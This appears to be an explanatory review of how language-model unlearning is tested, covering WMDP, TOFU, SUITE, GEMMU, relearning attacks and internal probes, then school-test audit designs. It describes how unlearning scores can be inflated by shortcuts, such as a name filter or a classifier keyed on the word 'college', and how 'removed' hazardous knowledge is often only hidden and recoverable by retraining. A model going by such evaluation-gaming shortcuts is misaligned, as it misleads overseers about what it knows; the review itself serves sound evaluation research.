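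This is some evidence against inflation, but it is a mild test. At an accuracy near 31%, 122 questions give a margin of error of about eight points either way. The private questions also came from the same writing process as the public ones, in the same format and perhaps from the same papers, much like the parallel form of Test B in the school district.

MMLU's virology questions come from other authors, and Zephyr's score on them fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing. Li and colleagues count this as damage because they wanted the model to keep introductory virology. An auditor could also take it as evidence that the removal reached well beyond the benchmark's own questions. A later experiment by another team, described below, weakens that interpretation.

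Developers still use the benchmark in much the same way. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), posted in November, introduces an unlearning method that trains on WMDP's forget sets, and reports the method's success on WMDP's questions.

### High scores without any removal

In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024, taken from a public list. They found that 82% judged success with one set of questions about the knowledge to forget and another about the knowledge to keep. Two benchmarks, WMDP and TOFU, appeared in 31% of the papers. They also showed that a program could do very well on both benchmarks without removing anything from a model.

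TOFU consists of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. A developer first trains a model on all of them, then tries to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Thaker and colleagues left the model unchanged and added a filter that searched each question and answer for the full name of an author on the forget list. If it found one, it replaced the answer with an apology. The filter blocked every question in the two smaller forget sets and 99.7% of those in the largest, where it missed a single pair that gave only a surname. It never blocked a question it should have let through.

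The filter is not unlearning, since all the knowledge is still in the weights. It works because every TOFU pair mentions one author by full name, which a person asking a real question might not do. The near-perfect result shows how little the questions vary.

For WMDP, the shortcut was an accident. A method called ECO trains a classifier to tell forget questions from retain questions, then garbles the model's input whenever the classifier flags one. Its developers trained the classifier on the benchmark's questions and ignored the forget sets. The test software puts a standard phrase before every question, which says that multiple-choice questions follow and names the topic. Many of the harmless topics had names such as "college biology", and no hazardous topic contained the word "college". The classifier had learned to look for that word. With the phrase in place it sorted the questions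 perfectly, but without it accuracy fell to 37%, worse than tossing a coin. (This applies to the first version of ECO, the current one when Thaker and colleagues wrote.)

Thaker and colleagues also built a classifier of their own, and its results matter more for the design of a re-test. When they trained it on WMDP's forget and retain texts, it could not tell hazardous questions from harmless ones at all, probably because research articles look nothing like exam questions. They then trained it on a random half of the questions and tested it on the other half. These are the resulting accuracies on WMDP, in per cent:

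| Questions | Original model | With the classifier, all questions | With the classifier, held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 63.7 | 32.8 | 31.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 44.0 | 40.5 | 39.8 |
| Chemistry | 45.8 | 38.2 | 34.8 |

The classifier did slightly better on the held-out half than on the full set, which shows that it could handle new questions from the same bank. The split could not show whether the classifier had learned to recognise hazardous subject matter or only the style of WMDP's question writers.

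Another experiment by Thaker and colleagues changes how RMU's low scores should be interpreted. They replaced one wrong option in each of a set of harmless MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in WMDP's biology forget set. The original Zephyr model generally did a little better, presumably because the odd option was easy to rule out. The RMU version lost 28 points over the whole exam and almost 30 in college biology, which left it close to guessing.

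A single word can stop an RMU model from answering a question it could otherwise answer correctly, and virology questions contain many such words. The fall to 25.9% on MMLU virology may therefore mean that the model has lost its knowledge of virology, or only that these words disrupt its answers. The WMDP scores are open to the same two explanations, and more four-option questions about viruses would not distinguish between them.

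### Reaching the same fact by another route

The cleanest way to tell these explanations apart is to ask for a fact without using the words that accompanied it in training. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) introduced SUITE, a benchmark that does this. It covers four topics, including the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster and the Salem witch trials. For each topic, they drew up 25 facts with the help of language models and checked them by hand.

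Each fact has three forms of question. A direct question names the topic and asks for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic, such as which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. An indirect question describes the topic without naming it, for example as the disaster of January 1986, so the model has to identify the event before it can recall the number.

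Every question also has 15 variants, of which ten are rewordings and five are fill-in-the-blank sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the variants for training and Gemini 3 Pro wrote those for testing, so that a model could not pass by adapting to one writer's style. UNCD-Agent lacks this separation. The separation is only partial, because the training and test questions cover the same 25 facts.

Peleg and colleagues compared SUITE with an imitation of an older benchmark, LKF, which uses only direct questions. They unlearned the Challenger topic from a small Llama model with three billion parameters, using several methods and two sets of training data. The narrow data had direct questions only. The broad data added reverse questions, along with more varied retain questions, some of them about other facts that involve the same shuttle. Indirect questions never appeared in training. The table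 shows the percentage of the 25 facts that the model still revealed:

| Method | Training data | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| RMU | Narrow | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| RMU | Broad | 8 | 68 | 96 | 100 |
| NPO | Narrow | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 |
| NPO | Broad | 8 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | Narrow | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
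| Gradient ascent, retain training | Broad | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| JensUn++ | Narrow | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| JensUn++ | Broad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

NPO is negative preference optimisation, which Lang and colleagues also tried. JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' method, trains the model to refuse politely even when the text already contains part of the right answer.

On the older test, only one of the 25 facts remained after unlearning with RMU. Adding indirect questions raised the count to 20, and reverse questions alone recovered all 25. For NPO, the count rose from four to 24.

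These jumps owe something to the way Peleg and colleagues count. A fact is known if *any* variant of any question draws it out, so every added form gives the model more chances to slip. Suppose that a share $p$ of the facts leaks under one form, and that each further form leaks facts at the same rate, independently of the others. With $k$ forms, the share that leaks at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

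For RMU, $p$ is 0.04, so counting alone would raise 4% to about 8% with two forms and 12% with three, but the actual figures were 80% and 100%. For NPO, starting from 16%, the formula gives 29% and 41%, against actual figures of 28% and 96%. (The true effect of counting is probably smaller, because a fact that leaks once is more likely to leak again.) The indirect questions thus found no more in the NPO model than another batch of direct questions might have, and the rise from 28% to 96% came from adding the reverse questions.

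Reverse questions also have a weakness, because the right answer within a topic is always the topic itself. A model that retains only the fact that Challenger was the famous shuttle disaster could answer most of them correctly without retaining the detail about the 73 seconds. Even the original model scored higher on them than on direct questions, 100% against 92%. NPO's 96% is good evidence that it had not erased the link between the facts and the event, but it does not show that the model could still state 24 facts about Challenger when asked. The indirect questions test that more fairly because the model has to produce the fact, and the gap for RMU on those questions is still very large.

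RMU seems to have tied the disruption to a name. Peleg and colleagues found that the model reacted to every capitalised "Challenger" but not to the word in lower case. After narrow training, its accuracy on harmless facts about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight, fell from 44% to zero. When a question didn't contain the name, the model kept facts it should have lost. A plausible reason lies in RMU's formula, which alters activations token by token. In the narrow data the name appeared only in the forget set, which makes it an easy cue for telling the two sets apart. "SARS-CoV-2" could have been the same kind of cue in biology.

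### What broader training data changed

With the broad data, the share of facts that the NPO model revealed in any form dropped from 96% to 12%. Almost all of this drop came from reverse questions, which were now part of the training and went from 92% to zero. The share revealed by direct and indirect questions together fell from 28% to 12%, so there was a much smaller improvement on a form that was not in the training data. Without indirect questions in the test, Peleg and colleagues could not have separated generalisation from the effect of training on the same question forms.

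With NPO, average accuracy on the retain questions was nearly the same after broad training (39.8%) as after narrow training (40.8%), so NPO did not improve simply by damaging the model more. The original model scored 51.1%. For gradient ascent with retain training, accuracy on these questions rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, so better data improved both forgetting and retention.

RMU hardly improved. Reverse questions still recovered 96% of the facts, even though RMU had now been trained on that form, and all forms together recovered 100%. Unfamiliar test questions therefore do not explain its failure. Stronger settings did not fix this either. At the highest learning rate Peleg and colleagues tried, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell to 23.5%, no better than guessing, yet 76% of the Challenger facts could still be recovered.

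The comparison between the two sets of data is not quite fair, because Peleg and colleagues chose the settings for the broad runs partly by their scores on SUITE's test, including its indirect questions, and the settings for the narrow runs by the older test. For NPO, this advantage cannot explain much of the difference. Across the seven settings they tried with the broad data, the share of facts revealed ranged from 4% to 44%, so even the worst result was far below 96%.

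The choice may matter more for smaller differences between methods. When Peleg and colleagues used the settings they had chosen on Challenger to unlearn all four topics one after another, gradient ascent with retain training left 38% of facts known on average, compared with 4% on Challenger alone. NPO left 29%. Removing four topics in a row is harder because later training can bring back earlier knowledge, and the new topics may be harder too. But settings overfitted to Challenger would also be expected to do much worse on other topics. The unlearning comparison with RMU covers only one topic and one small model.

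### Pictures and words

With models that accept images, a user can also vary a question by showing a photograph of a landmark instead of naming it. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed eight earlier benchmarks for unlearning in such models. Five measured forgetting and retention on the same examples used for training. The other three kept only some of their test material separate from the training data, and two of these split the forget set but not the retain set.

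Their replacement, GEMMU, covers 139 concepts drawn from real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. Each concept has five images for training and ten for testing, and the test questions are worded differently from the training questions. Chew and colleagues chose each method's settings on the training examples alone, which avoids the advantage that Peleg and colleagues' broad runs had.

Chew and colleagues found the gap expected from overfitting. In their main example, accuracy on the forget set was lower for the images used in training than for new images of the same things, so testing on the training images made the removal look more complete than it was. On the retain set, accuracy was higher for the training images, which made the model look less damaged than it was. They show these gaps as curves and give no figures for their size.

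The gap was much smaller when the questions contained only text. Chew and colleagues attribute the difference to variety in the input. Photographs of Tokyo Tower differ in angle, light and background, so a model can learn to fail on five of them and still recognize the tower in others. In text, the concept has the same name every time, which makes answers to reworded questions easier to suppress but does not make the suppression more thorough. GEMMU's training and test questions cover the same knowledge in different words, roughly as SUITE's direct questions do. A small gap on such questions could therefore coexist with a very large gap on indirect ones.

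The benchmark's most striking result comes from comparing pictures with text. These are accuracies on multiple-choice questions for the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, in per cent, all on test examples:

| Method | Forget, with image | Forget, text only | Retain, with image | Retain, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.86 | 79.89 | 72.29 | 80.00 |
| RMU | 4.54 | 74.11 | 65.74 | 75.86 |
| SCRUB | 19.17 | 75.19 | 69.50 | 80.03 |
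| KL minimisation | 47.26 | 30.81 | 68.87 | 79.31 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 4.33 | 0.00 | 48.49 | 69.29 |

After RMU, the model answered 4.54% of questions correctly when given a picture of the subject and 74.11% when given its name. The link between the subject's appearance and the facts about it was lost, but the facts were nearly intact. Another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, showed the same pattern, with 2.48% for pictures and 83.91% for text. A developer who tested only with pictures would report almost complete removal, yet a user could still retrieve the knowledge by typing a name.

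A score of 4.54% is also far below chance. Like Lang and colleagues' below-chance results, this suggests a disturbance in how the model answers, which is more than a lack of knowledge. The disturbance was at least specific to the forgotten concepts, because the model still answered 65.74% of the retain questions with images.

Chew and colleagues define the training data to include both text questions and questions with images, and they use both to choose the settings, so text is not an unseen modality here. RMU left the text knowledge in place even though its training included text, much as it left the answers to reverse questions in place on SUITE. KL minimisation, a form of gradient ascent with a drift penalty, failed in the other direction, suppressing text answers more than image answers.

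GEMMU also ranked methods differently from an older benchmark, which had placed MANU, a method that deletes selected neurons, above gradient ascent with retain training. On GEMMU, using LLaVA, gradient ascent with retain training came first of nine methods and MANU came sixth. This suggests that older benchmarks may not even order methods correctly, but Chew and colleagues changed several things at once. They used new test examples, tuned each method separately and replaced invented facts with real ones. Tuning alone can reverse a ranking. RMU clearly beat KL minimisation when both used the same learning rate, but clearly lost when that rate was five times higher.

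The move to real facts probably matters a good deal for capability removal. Many benchmarks, including TOFU, first train invented facts into a model and then remove them. When Chew and colleagues used NPO to unlearn matched sets of real and invented faces and landmarks, accuracy on the invented ones dropped sharply within one pass through the data, while accuracy on the real ones declined much more slowly. A developer can remove an invented fact without losing anything else by going back to the weights from before it was added. Knowledge from a model's original training has no such earlier version, and it may be hard to separate from knowledge worth keeping. Success on invented facts is therefore a poor guide to whether a method can remove something like attack techniques.

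### Which changes to a test find the most

Fresh questions from the same bank revealed the least remaining knowledge. Thaker and colleagues' held-out half revealed nothing that the full set had not, and WMDP's private questions gave results consistent with its public ones. New wording alone revealed little more. The older test, which showed 4% of facts remaining after RMU, already used questions reworded by a different language model, yet it missed nearly all the knowledge that the indirect questions revealed.

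More aggressive rewording made little difference once the training data were broad. After unlearning the four topics, Peleg and colleagues tried questions in French and Spanish, role-play and other jailbreaks, none of which they had used for training or for choosing settings. These raised the share of known facts by at most two percentage points for any method on any of the three models. The trial did not include RMU, and a model that reacts to a particular name might do worse.

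Changing the question format sometimes helps reveal knowledge that a model has kept. Thaker and colleagues cite earlier work on a model that Microsoft researchers had trained on ordinary passages of text to forget the Harry Potter books. The model still accurately answered multiple-choice questions about them. For WMDP and UNCD, which use four-option questions, the natural change would be to open questions, since that is how a person would seek help with an attack.

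The largest gaps appeared when the question left out the name or picture that training had linked to the forgotten material. But their size depended on the unlearning method as much as on the question. Indirect questions elicited 19 more facts from RMU's model, three more from NPO's and none from JensUn++'s. An auditor who does not know how a model was altered would need to test for the same knowledge in several ways, because a single test might happen to be one on which the method does well.

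None of these re-tests properly covers new concepts, which matter most for reallocation. SUITE asks about the same 25 facts in training and testing, and GEMMU's test images show the same 139 things as its training images. The nearest evidence is that unlearning spread to facts outside the forget set that developers had meant to keep, such as introductory virology and the first flight of the shuttle. But the questions about those facts shared names or vocabulary with the forget set, so they cannot show whether the facts are gone. To find out, a developer could list 50 facts about a topic, train the model to unlearn 25, and ask about the other 25 both directly and indirectly. If the model failed the direct questions but answered the indirect ones, the training would have suppressed a name without removing the facts. If it answered both, the forget set would have been too narrow.

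## Tests by brief retraining and by internal traces

If unlearning has made a model answer badly whenever a topic comes up, it may fail every question on that topic, even original ones, while the facts stay in its weights. Researchers have therefore also retrained unlearned models briefly to see whether the knowledge returns, or looked for traces of it in the models' internal activity. Both methods have found a great deal of knowledge that ordinary questions missed. But retraining can also teach a model something new, and it is hard to tell from internal traces what a person could do with the model.

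### Hidden and removed knowledge

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by imagining that a fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 instead, a model trained on that world's text would have slightly different weights. Unlearning removes the date if it erases this difference, so that nobody could tell from the unlearned weights which year was right. In symbols,

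$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0$$

where $\theta$ is the original weights, $U$ is the unlearning procedure, $Y$ is the right answer, and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the mutual information is above zero but the model no longer gives the answer, the knowledge is hidden.

Deeb and Roger accept that hiding knowledge may be good enough for safety if nobody can undo it. But a developer cannot try every way of extracting an answer, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public.

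### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Researchers had already measured how fast an unlearned model relearned a subject, but they had no way of knowing how fast a model that truly lacked the knowledge would learn it. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by testing the model on facts left out of the retraining. They choose facts that the model knows and that give no clue to one another, such as the dates of unrelated historical events. They unlearn all of them, retrain the model on four fifths, and test it on the remaining fifth. If the model now gets those facts right, they were probably in its weights all along.

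They ran the test on Llama 3 8B with three sets of facts from the model's original training: events of the 20th century, general exam questions, and a version of WMDP filtered to reduce overlap between questions. The unlearning data were in prose, but the retraining data and the test questions were both multiple choice, so retraining also gave the model practice with the test format. Their measure compares it with the original model after the same practice:

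$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on held-out facts after retraining}}{\text{original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining}}$$

The recovery rate was above 88% for every method tested, including RMU, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. The rate overstates recovery somewhat because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a model with no knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 42% from guessing, and a rate of 88% would mean that about 80% of the knowledge had come back.

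Deeb and Roger also retrained the Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had used RMU on to remove hazardous knowledge, and it regained most of its lost accuracy on hazardous questions. This makes it more likely that the model scored low on virology because RMU had disrupted its answers, not because it had lost the knowledge.

They checked the test with invented birthdays. A model that had never seen these dates was trained on four fifths of them and then scored at most 31.2% on the rest. That is slightly above chance, but luck could explain it because it is the best of several results on a small test. They then hid the birthdays in another model by training only one half of its layers on them and applying the unlearning only to the other half. Unlearning cut its accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

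A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one, because Deeb and Roger expect that a method could defeat the test by hiding each fact in a separate part of the network. The test also requires that learning one fact does not help with the others, so it does not work for skills such as programming, where practice on one task helps with the next. A developer could use it to check whether a model still knows particular software flaws, but not whether it can plan an attack.

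### Newer methods on the same test

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used the held-out-fact design on Llama-3.1-8B. These are accuracies in per cent for RMU and for the best combination that includes their own method, MCU:

| Facts | Original | RMU, unlearned | RMU, retrained | MCU combination, unlearned | MCU combination, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
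| Cybersecurity (WMDP) | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Biology (WMDP) | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Historical dates | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

The two cybersecurity scores are less than three points apart before retraining and 23 points apart afterwards, so an ordinary removal score would have missed most of the difference between the methods. Much of the improvement comes from CIR, an earlier technique in the combination. In cybersecurity, accuracy after retraining was 55.8% with the base method alone, 37.2% with CIR added, and 31.6% with both CIR and MCU added.

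MCU is based on the finding that a model's activations vary mostly along a few directions that many texts share. Ordinary unlearning mainly shifts activations along those directions, and retraining easily shifts them back. MCU leaves the shared directions out of the loss, which pushes the changes into less prominent ones. According to Xiao and colleagues' theory, retraining takes far longer to reverse these changes and may never do so reliably. That would explain the low scores, but a change that is hard to reverse might still hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

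### When retraining adds knowledge

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that some of the "recovered" knowledge may come from the retraining used to test for it. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten about each of the 200 invented authors in TOFU. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model that could not have known about these people because it was released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly. An auditor who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might have mistaken it for hidden knowledge.

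Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to patterns across the benchmark. For example, right answers might tend to be longer than wrong ones. Some of the gain could also come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. And unless all ten questions about an author are on the same side of the split, one can reveal the answer to another.

The experiment is a serious problem for retraining tests on TOFU, but less so for Deeb and Roger's, whose invented birthdays came close to passing the same check. The check is harder to run on historical dates or WMDP, because a comparable model without that knowledge is hard to find. Xiao and colleagues' results offer some indirect reassurance, because they retrained all their biology models on the same kind of data, yet one rose to 49.8% and the MCU model only to 26.4%. If the data alone had taught the held-out answers, both should have improved,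 unless MCU also makes a model slow to learn.

Feng and colleagues themselves cite a case that reteaching can hardly explain. Another team took a model whose biology accuracy had fallen from 64.4% to 29.9% after RMU and retrained it on a handful of examples from outside the forget set. Its accuracy rose to 62.4%, though so few examples could not have taught it the answers to hundreds of questions.

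They make a similar objection to optimised prompts, which are strings of text that a program adjusts until a model gives the unlearned answers. They estimate that one such string could hold about 1,500 bits of information, and that the answers it drew out amounted to about 1,430. But this shows only that the string could have held the answers. Its makers tuned it on fewer than ten questions, which could not have supplied the answers to all the others.

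Feng and colleagues found that retraining usually restored knowledge with fewer examples when its data had the same format as the unlearning data. Retraining restored accuracy when they judged a model by the answer letter to which it gave the highest probability, but much less when they compared the probabilities of the full answers, especially after NPO. Two auditors who used different data formats or scoring methods could therefore retrain the same model and disagree about whether its knowledge had returned.

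Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit how much information a test may add and disclose that limit, although they admit that current ways of measuring it are crude. They also want results for several formats, since a model that can still give the information in any of them has not unlearned it. For memorised text, they suggest testing whether a prompt much shorter than a passage can make the model reproduce it. If one can, the unlearning has failed, but if no such prompt turns up, the result is inconclusive.

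### Traces inside the model

Internal measures do not depend on getting the model to answer. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated how strongly each neuron raised or lowered the probability of an unlearned answer. If unlearning removes knowledge, the neurons that support the answer should lose influence. In most of the models, the larger change was that influence against the answer grew, which suggests the knowledge was still there but suppressed.

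Retraining supported the same conclusion. After gradient ascent, a Llama model got every selected question about celebrities wrong, but after retraining on a tenth of them, it got 68% of the others right. The questions had three options, so new guesses would be right about a third of the time. The 68% score is therefore good evidence of hidden knowledge, but many of the lower scores that Yang and colleagues count as recovery could come from guessing.

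Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measure whether a model's internal activity reveals that a text belonged to the forget set. They feed the same texts to the original model and the unlearned one and record the activity in the final hidden layer, $B$ and $U$. A simple classifier for each model then predicts membership of the forget set, $Y$, and the training pushes the two classifiers to agree. The information about $Y$ that both can use is the residual knowledge:

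$$I(Y;B)=I_{\text{removed}}+I_{\text{residual}},\qquad I(Y;U)=I_{\text{new}}+I_{\text{residual}}$$

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information. On TOFU, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, residual knowledge was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 for a model retrained without the forget set. Across three model families, residual knowledge correlated at 0.60 to 0.71 with how well further training could undo the unlearning.

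RMU's good result is hard to reconcile with the retraining tests. Yang and colleagues also unlearned part of TOFU from a smaller Llama model and measured how much its answers overlapped with the correct ones. After retraining, overlap rose from 14% to 88% for RMU but only from 19% to 49% for gradient ascent, the reverse of Goel and colleagues' ranking. Patterns common to TOFU's questions could have raised both scores, but they do not readily explain why RMU's rose so much more. A likelier reason for the conflict is that RMU scrambles the activations that the classifiers use. Deeb and Roger report that such classifiers do poorly on RMU models even though people can still get hazardous answers from those models.

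Goel and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound, so a low value does not rule out a problem. A high value is a warning, but it is weak evidence that the model could be put to harmful use, because the estimate concerns whether the model recognises a text. A model might recognise a report about a cyberattack without being able to explain the attack.

### Comparing with models that never saw the data

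Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, compare unlearned image classifiers with ten models retrained from scratch without one class of images. Using ten models shows how much retrained models differ from one another by chance. These are some of the results for the image set CIFAR-10:

| Model | Accuracy on removed class | Similarity to retrained models | Accuracy of a new final layer on removed class |
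|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 0.580 | 98.20% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 0.800 | 45.14% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 46.02% |
| SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 70.24% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.087 | 74.68% |

The similarity column compares the models' internal responses to images of the removed class. For the last column, Yong and colleagues kept each network fixed and trained a new final layer with the original labels. Even a network that had never seen the class scored 45%, because the new layer had learned from labelled examples of it. Without that 45% for comparison, an auditor might have read SCRUB's 46% as proof of hidden knowledge.

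All seven unlearning methods fell outside the normal range of retrained models on nearly all of six internal measures, but this does not mean the removed knowledge was recoverable. Yong and colleagues trained some of the unlearned models on a few images of the removed class. SSD recovered the class sooner than models that had never seen it, which suggests that some knowledge of it remained. Amnesiac did not recover the class in any of three runs, although its internal responses were far less like those of retrained models than SSD's were. A model inside the normal range could also have kept knowledge that these measures miss.

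*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) tests formal guarantees that an unlearned model is almost indistinguishable from one that never saw the forget set. The auditor trains and unlearns a model many times, varying the forget set at random, and then guesses from each unlearned model which data the set contained. If the guesses are right too often, the guarantee is false, though a false guarantee can also pass the test. Methods with a mathematical guarantee passed, while common methods without one left clear traces.

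These comparisons suit the removal of particular data better than capability removal, which has no such reference model. A model could lose every trace of one report on an attack and still know the attack from other reports. A retraining test is more informative about harmful use, especially if the weights are public, because it measures answers someone could obtain.

### Measures that guide training

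Developers now use these tests to show that their methods work. Xiao and colleagues and *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) each score a new unlearning method with Deeb and Roger's retraining test. Reusing the test this way can inflate scores, as with any benchmark. When Xiao and colleagues varied one setting of MCU, biology accuracy after retraining ranged from 24.2% to 36.7%. They did not report the most favourable setting as their main result, but an automated loop that selected for low scores would pick it.

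Yang and colleagues put an internal measure into the training. Their method penalises any growth in the influence of neurons that suppress the unlearned answer. The measure improves afterwards, but that is weak evidence because the method trains for it directly. Accuracy after retraining is more convincing evidence because the penalty did not use it. It was 15%, compared with 48% for the same method without the penalty.

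Goel and colleagues suggest that future methods could minimise residual knowledge during unlearning. The correlation between residual knowledge and recovery may then no longer hold, because it comes from models that were not trained to score well on the measure. Training could make forget texts harder for a simple classifier to recognise without removing the facts from the model.

A test-and-unlearn loop could also retrain a copy of the model in every round, see which held-out facts came back, and write more forget data about them. This would find knowledge that questions alone miss. But those facts would then have guided the training, and the model might become resistant to that one form of retraining. Under Deeb and Roger's much stricter ideal, developers would minimise the highest accuracy that *any* attack could recover. To measure how far a loop falls short of this ideal, someone would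 need to test the finished model with facts and a recovery method the loop had never used.

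## Trials of audit questions in school tests, and a design for unlearning

Examiners can mix audit items, which are questions that test preparation has not covered, into the main test instead of giving them separately. Pupils then answer them under the same conditions and with the same effort as the other questions. Koretz and Béguin proposed this for schools in 2010 and called the result a self-monitoring assessment. If pupils do much better on the predictable questions than on the audit items, their scores may be inflated.

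New York State has tried audit questions in school tests three times, with mixed results. They should work better in unlearning, because a developer can choose at random what to hide from the loop.

### Two kinds of audit item

A content audit item covers something that matters to the target but that the ordinary questions leave out, so it can reveal reallocation. A style audit item can reveal coaching, because it covers the same content as an ordinary question without the usual incidental features. For example, *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) suggests a question on Pythagoras' theorem that needs a calculator and has no whole-number answer, to catch pupils who have only memorised 3:4:5.

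Koretz and Béguin cite a study of maths questions from the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. Test-takers found a question easier if it resembled another in both content and style than if it shared only the content. Questions that shared only the style were the hardest, perhaps because people responded to how the question looked instead of what it asked. An unlearning audit could include questions of this third kind, with harmless content but the same style as the benchmark's. If a model fails them, some of its removal score comes from the style of the questions.

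Both kinds of audit item depend on a clear idea of what the score is meant to represent. Soon after No Child Left Behind became law, the board that governs NAEP asked a panel how to use NAEP as a check on state tests. The panel decided that any growth on NAEP, however small, should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because the tests differed in format, difficulty and other ways. By that standard, a state could report a gain ten times as large as its gain on NAEP and still pass. Koretz and Béguin reply that the panel confused the design of the test with what the score is meant to represent. The format usually doesn't matter in itself, so if a gain disappears when the format changes, there is good reason to doubt the gain.

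### Adding audit items at the start or later

The timing matters because examiners repeat some questions, called linking questions, to compare one year's pupils with the next. If this year's pupils do better on the linking questions than last year's, the examiners conclude that pupils have improved. If this year's pupils do equally well on the linking questions but better on the rest of the paper, the examiners conclude that the rest was easier.

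Many testing programmes make the comparison with an item response model, which gives the probability that pupil $j$ answers question $i$ correctly:

$$P(X_{ij}=1)=\gamma_i+(1-\gamma_i)\,\frac{e^{\alpha_i(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}{1+e^{\alpha_i(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the pupil's proficiency, $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty, $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the question separates stronger pupils from weaker ones, and $\gamma_i$ is the chance of a lucky guess. Linking works only if a question's difficulty stays the same from year to year. Coaching makes the question easier without raising proficiency.

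If the first paper includes audit items, examiners can estimate the difficulty of every question before anyone has had time to coach. A year later, they fit the model twice, once with all difficulties fixed and once with the difficulties of the linking questions allowed to change. If the second version fits clearly better and the linking questions have become easier relative to the audit items, coaching or reallocation is a likely cause.

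The drawback is that the examiners must guess in advance which patterns teachers will exploit. If they guess badly, the audit misses the inflation in scores. Coaches can also study the audit items once they have appeared in a test. If the examiners wait a few years, they can read the old papers and preparation books and aim their audit items at tricks that people actually use, but by then coaching may have distorted the linking questions and therefore the scale.

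Suppose linking questions and audit items are equally hard, and pupils without coaching would get 60% of either set right. After two years of coaching, pupils get 70% of the linking questions right, although they know no more maths than before. When the examiners introduce the audit items, pupils get 60% of them right, so the ten-point gap is all inflation. But the linking procedure has already counted the rise from 60% to 70% as progress in maths. Pupils who had really made that progress would get 70% on equally hard questions, so the procedure treats the audit items as harder than they are, and the audit can detect only inflation that arises later.

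Koretz and Béguin describe five designs that deal with this in different ways:

| When audit items enter the test | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| First year, same items every year | All questions share one scale | Examiners must guess what coaches will exploit, and coaches can learn the items |
| First year, in several sets used in turn | One scale, and the items are harder to coach | Examiners must still guess |
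| After two or more years | Items can target known tricks | Earlier inflation is hidden |
| Some in the first year, more later | The early items put the later ones on the original scale | Takes up more of the test |
| Later, after pupils elsewhere have taken them with the linking questions | One scale, and items can target known tricks | Schools elsewhere gain little by taking part, and their pupils may not try |

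Auditors who lack a common scale can still compare groups of pupils. If the audit items are harder by the same amount for everyone, their difficulty cannot explain why the gap between scores on ordinary questions and audit items is wider in some schools than in others. Koretz and Béguin report that Koretz and Barron had earlier tried something similar in Kentucky. The state reused some of its questions, so the researchers could check whether schools with fast-rising scores did relatively worse on new ones. They found a modest tendency to do so in three of four maths comparisons and none in reading. The new questions resembled the old ones, so coaching may have helped pupils with both.

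### Three trials in New York

New York was a good place for a first trial because its maths scores were already known to be inflated. The average score on its eighth-grade test rose nearly seven times as much in the first three years of the testing programme as the state's NAEP score did over the four-year period that included them. State officials publicly called the results misleading, promised less predictable tests and agreed to support research. Koretz and colleagues wanted to find out whether audit items could detect inflation, not to measure how much there was.

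They compared years of old questions with the state's curriculum standards and looked for each stage at which the test had become narrower than the subject. This gave them four types of audit item:

| What had become too narrow | What the audit item covered |
|---|---|
| The state's standards | Content in NAEP's framework or the Massachusetts standards but not in New York's |
| The choice of standards to test | A New York standard that the test had always left out |
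| The wording of a standard | A slightly broader version of the same skill |
| The questions on a standard | The same standard with different details or another presentation |

For example, a standard might list several ways to move a shape on a grid, while the questions only asked pupils to rotate it. An audit item of the fourth type would ask for one of the other movements. Most of the audit items in the first two trials came from published tests, including NAEP and an international survey.

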